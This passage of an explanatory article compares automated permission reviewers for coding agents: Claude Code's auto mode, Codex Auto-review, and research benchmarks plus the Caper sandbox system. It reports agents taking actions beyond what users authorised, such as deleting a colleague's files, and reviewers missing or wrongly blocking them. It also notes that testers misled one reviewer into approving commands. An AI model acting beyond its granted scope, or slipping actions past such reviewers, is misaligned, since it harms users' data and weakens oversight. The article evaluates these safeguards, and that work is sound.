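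In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. It sometimes read too much into vague requests, or took the user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one. If a user lets an agent delete one old branch, for example, the reviewer may wrongly treat this as permission to delete others. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

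The two error rates are hard to compare without knowing how common overeager actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were overeager, the reviewer would catch about 8 of them and block about 40 benign actions, or 0.4% of the benign total. Roughly five of every six blocks would then be false alarms. The first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 but block around 850 benign actions, so adding the second stage would prevent about 800 unnecessary blocks but miss about one more overeager action.

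A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent often finds another way to do the work, while a missed action might destroy someone's database. But 40 false alarms would be harder to justify if only one action in 10,000 were overeager.

False alarms can also make a reviewer look more useful than it is. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But if a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of benign actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so the share of sessions with a block doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

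### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

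This difference doesn't prove that auto mode prevented the harm, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action personally when changing production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because mistakes there do more damage. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful sessions in that mode will look lower.

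Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, separately tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it.

Anthropic doesn't present the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review. In March, it wrote that auto mode is much safer than skipping permission checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

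### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, Auto-review, reviews few actions because most stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

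OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

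In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Anthropic's reviewer caught about 83% of a small set of real cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. To measure how smoothly the system works, OpenAI also tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of those users may have approved without reading, so this agreement doesn't necessarily show good judgment.

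Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't guarantee security. They report that human and automated testers misled it into approving commands. It also doesn't review harmful actions inside the sandbox.

### Independent tests with vague requests

Outside researchers have found far higher miss rates using deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs and deleting old branches. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task. Many of the forbidden targets had names similar to the permitted ones, and some requests only hinted at what the user wanted.

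Claude tried 142 actions that went beyond what the answer key permitted, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%. Of the allowed actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. In this test, those files included live records of jobs and stored data, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it did check, or 70.3%. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it checked.

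These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues say. Anthropic's cases came from employees' ordinary work, while this test put an ambiguous choice in almost every task. The benchmark measures how the reviewer handles such choices but not how often they come up in ordinary use.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and with Codex and Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the three products. The reviewers' blocking rates for permitted and forbidden actions did not differ significantly, so there was little sign that they could tell the two apart.

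The researchers looked at why the reviewers missed so much. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own. The agent proposed to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Most people would consider this a mistake, but nobody had told the reviewer about the restriction. Still, Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so the reviewer arguably should have stopped some of these actions.

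The same reviewers judged the same actions far better when Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Out-of-scope actions missed: scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
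| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures in the table come from a repeat of the test. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its decisions vary even when nothing else changes.

With stronger reviewer models, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a missing answer as a block.

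A clear statement of scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated the tasks with such a statement, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Preventing these actions is better than catching them afterwards, but the researchers took the statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the limits in advance and state them correctly.

Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, mostly because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. This is nearly the opposite of the usual error at Anthropic, where the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged the consent.

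The results also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using the same procedure and found that tool output didn't reduce misses overall when the request was vague, but cut them from 9% to 2% once the scope was clear. For example, if the user is allowed to cancel only their own jobs and the agent cancels one by number, an earlier search result may be the only evidence of whose job it is. In the test Anthropic describes, it added tool output and the agent's messages together, so the result doesn't show the effect of tool output alone.

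### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer may still have to guess what a command will do on a particular computer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A reviewer model compares this record with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

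The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both versions of a task or neither, because the command was the same in both. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so its result doesn't measure the product customers use.

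Caper can undo changes only inside the container. It can't take back an email or a payment, so commands that need to reach other services remain difficult. Its reviewer must still decide whether the user wanted the effects it observed.
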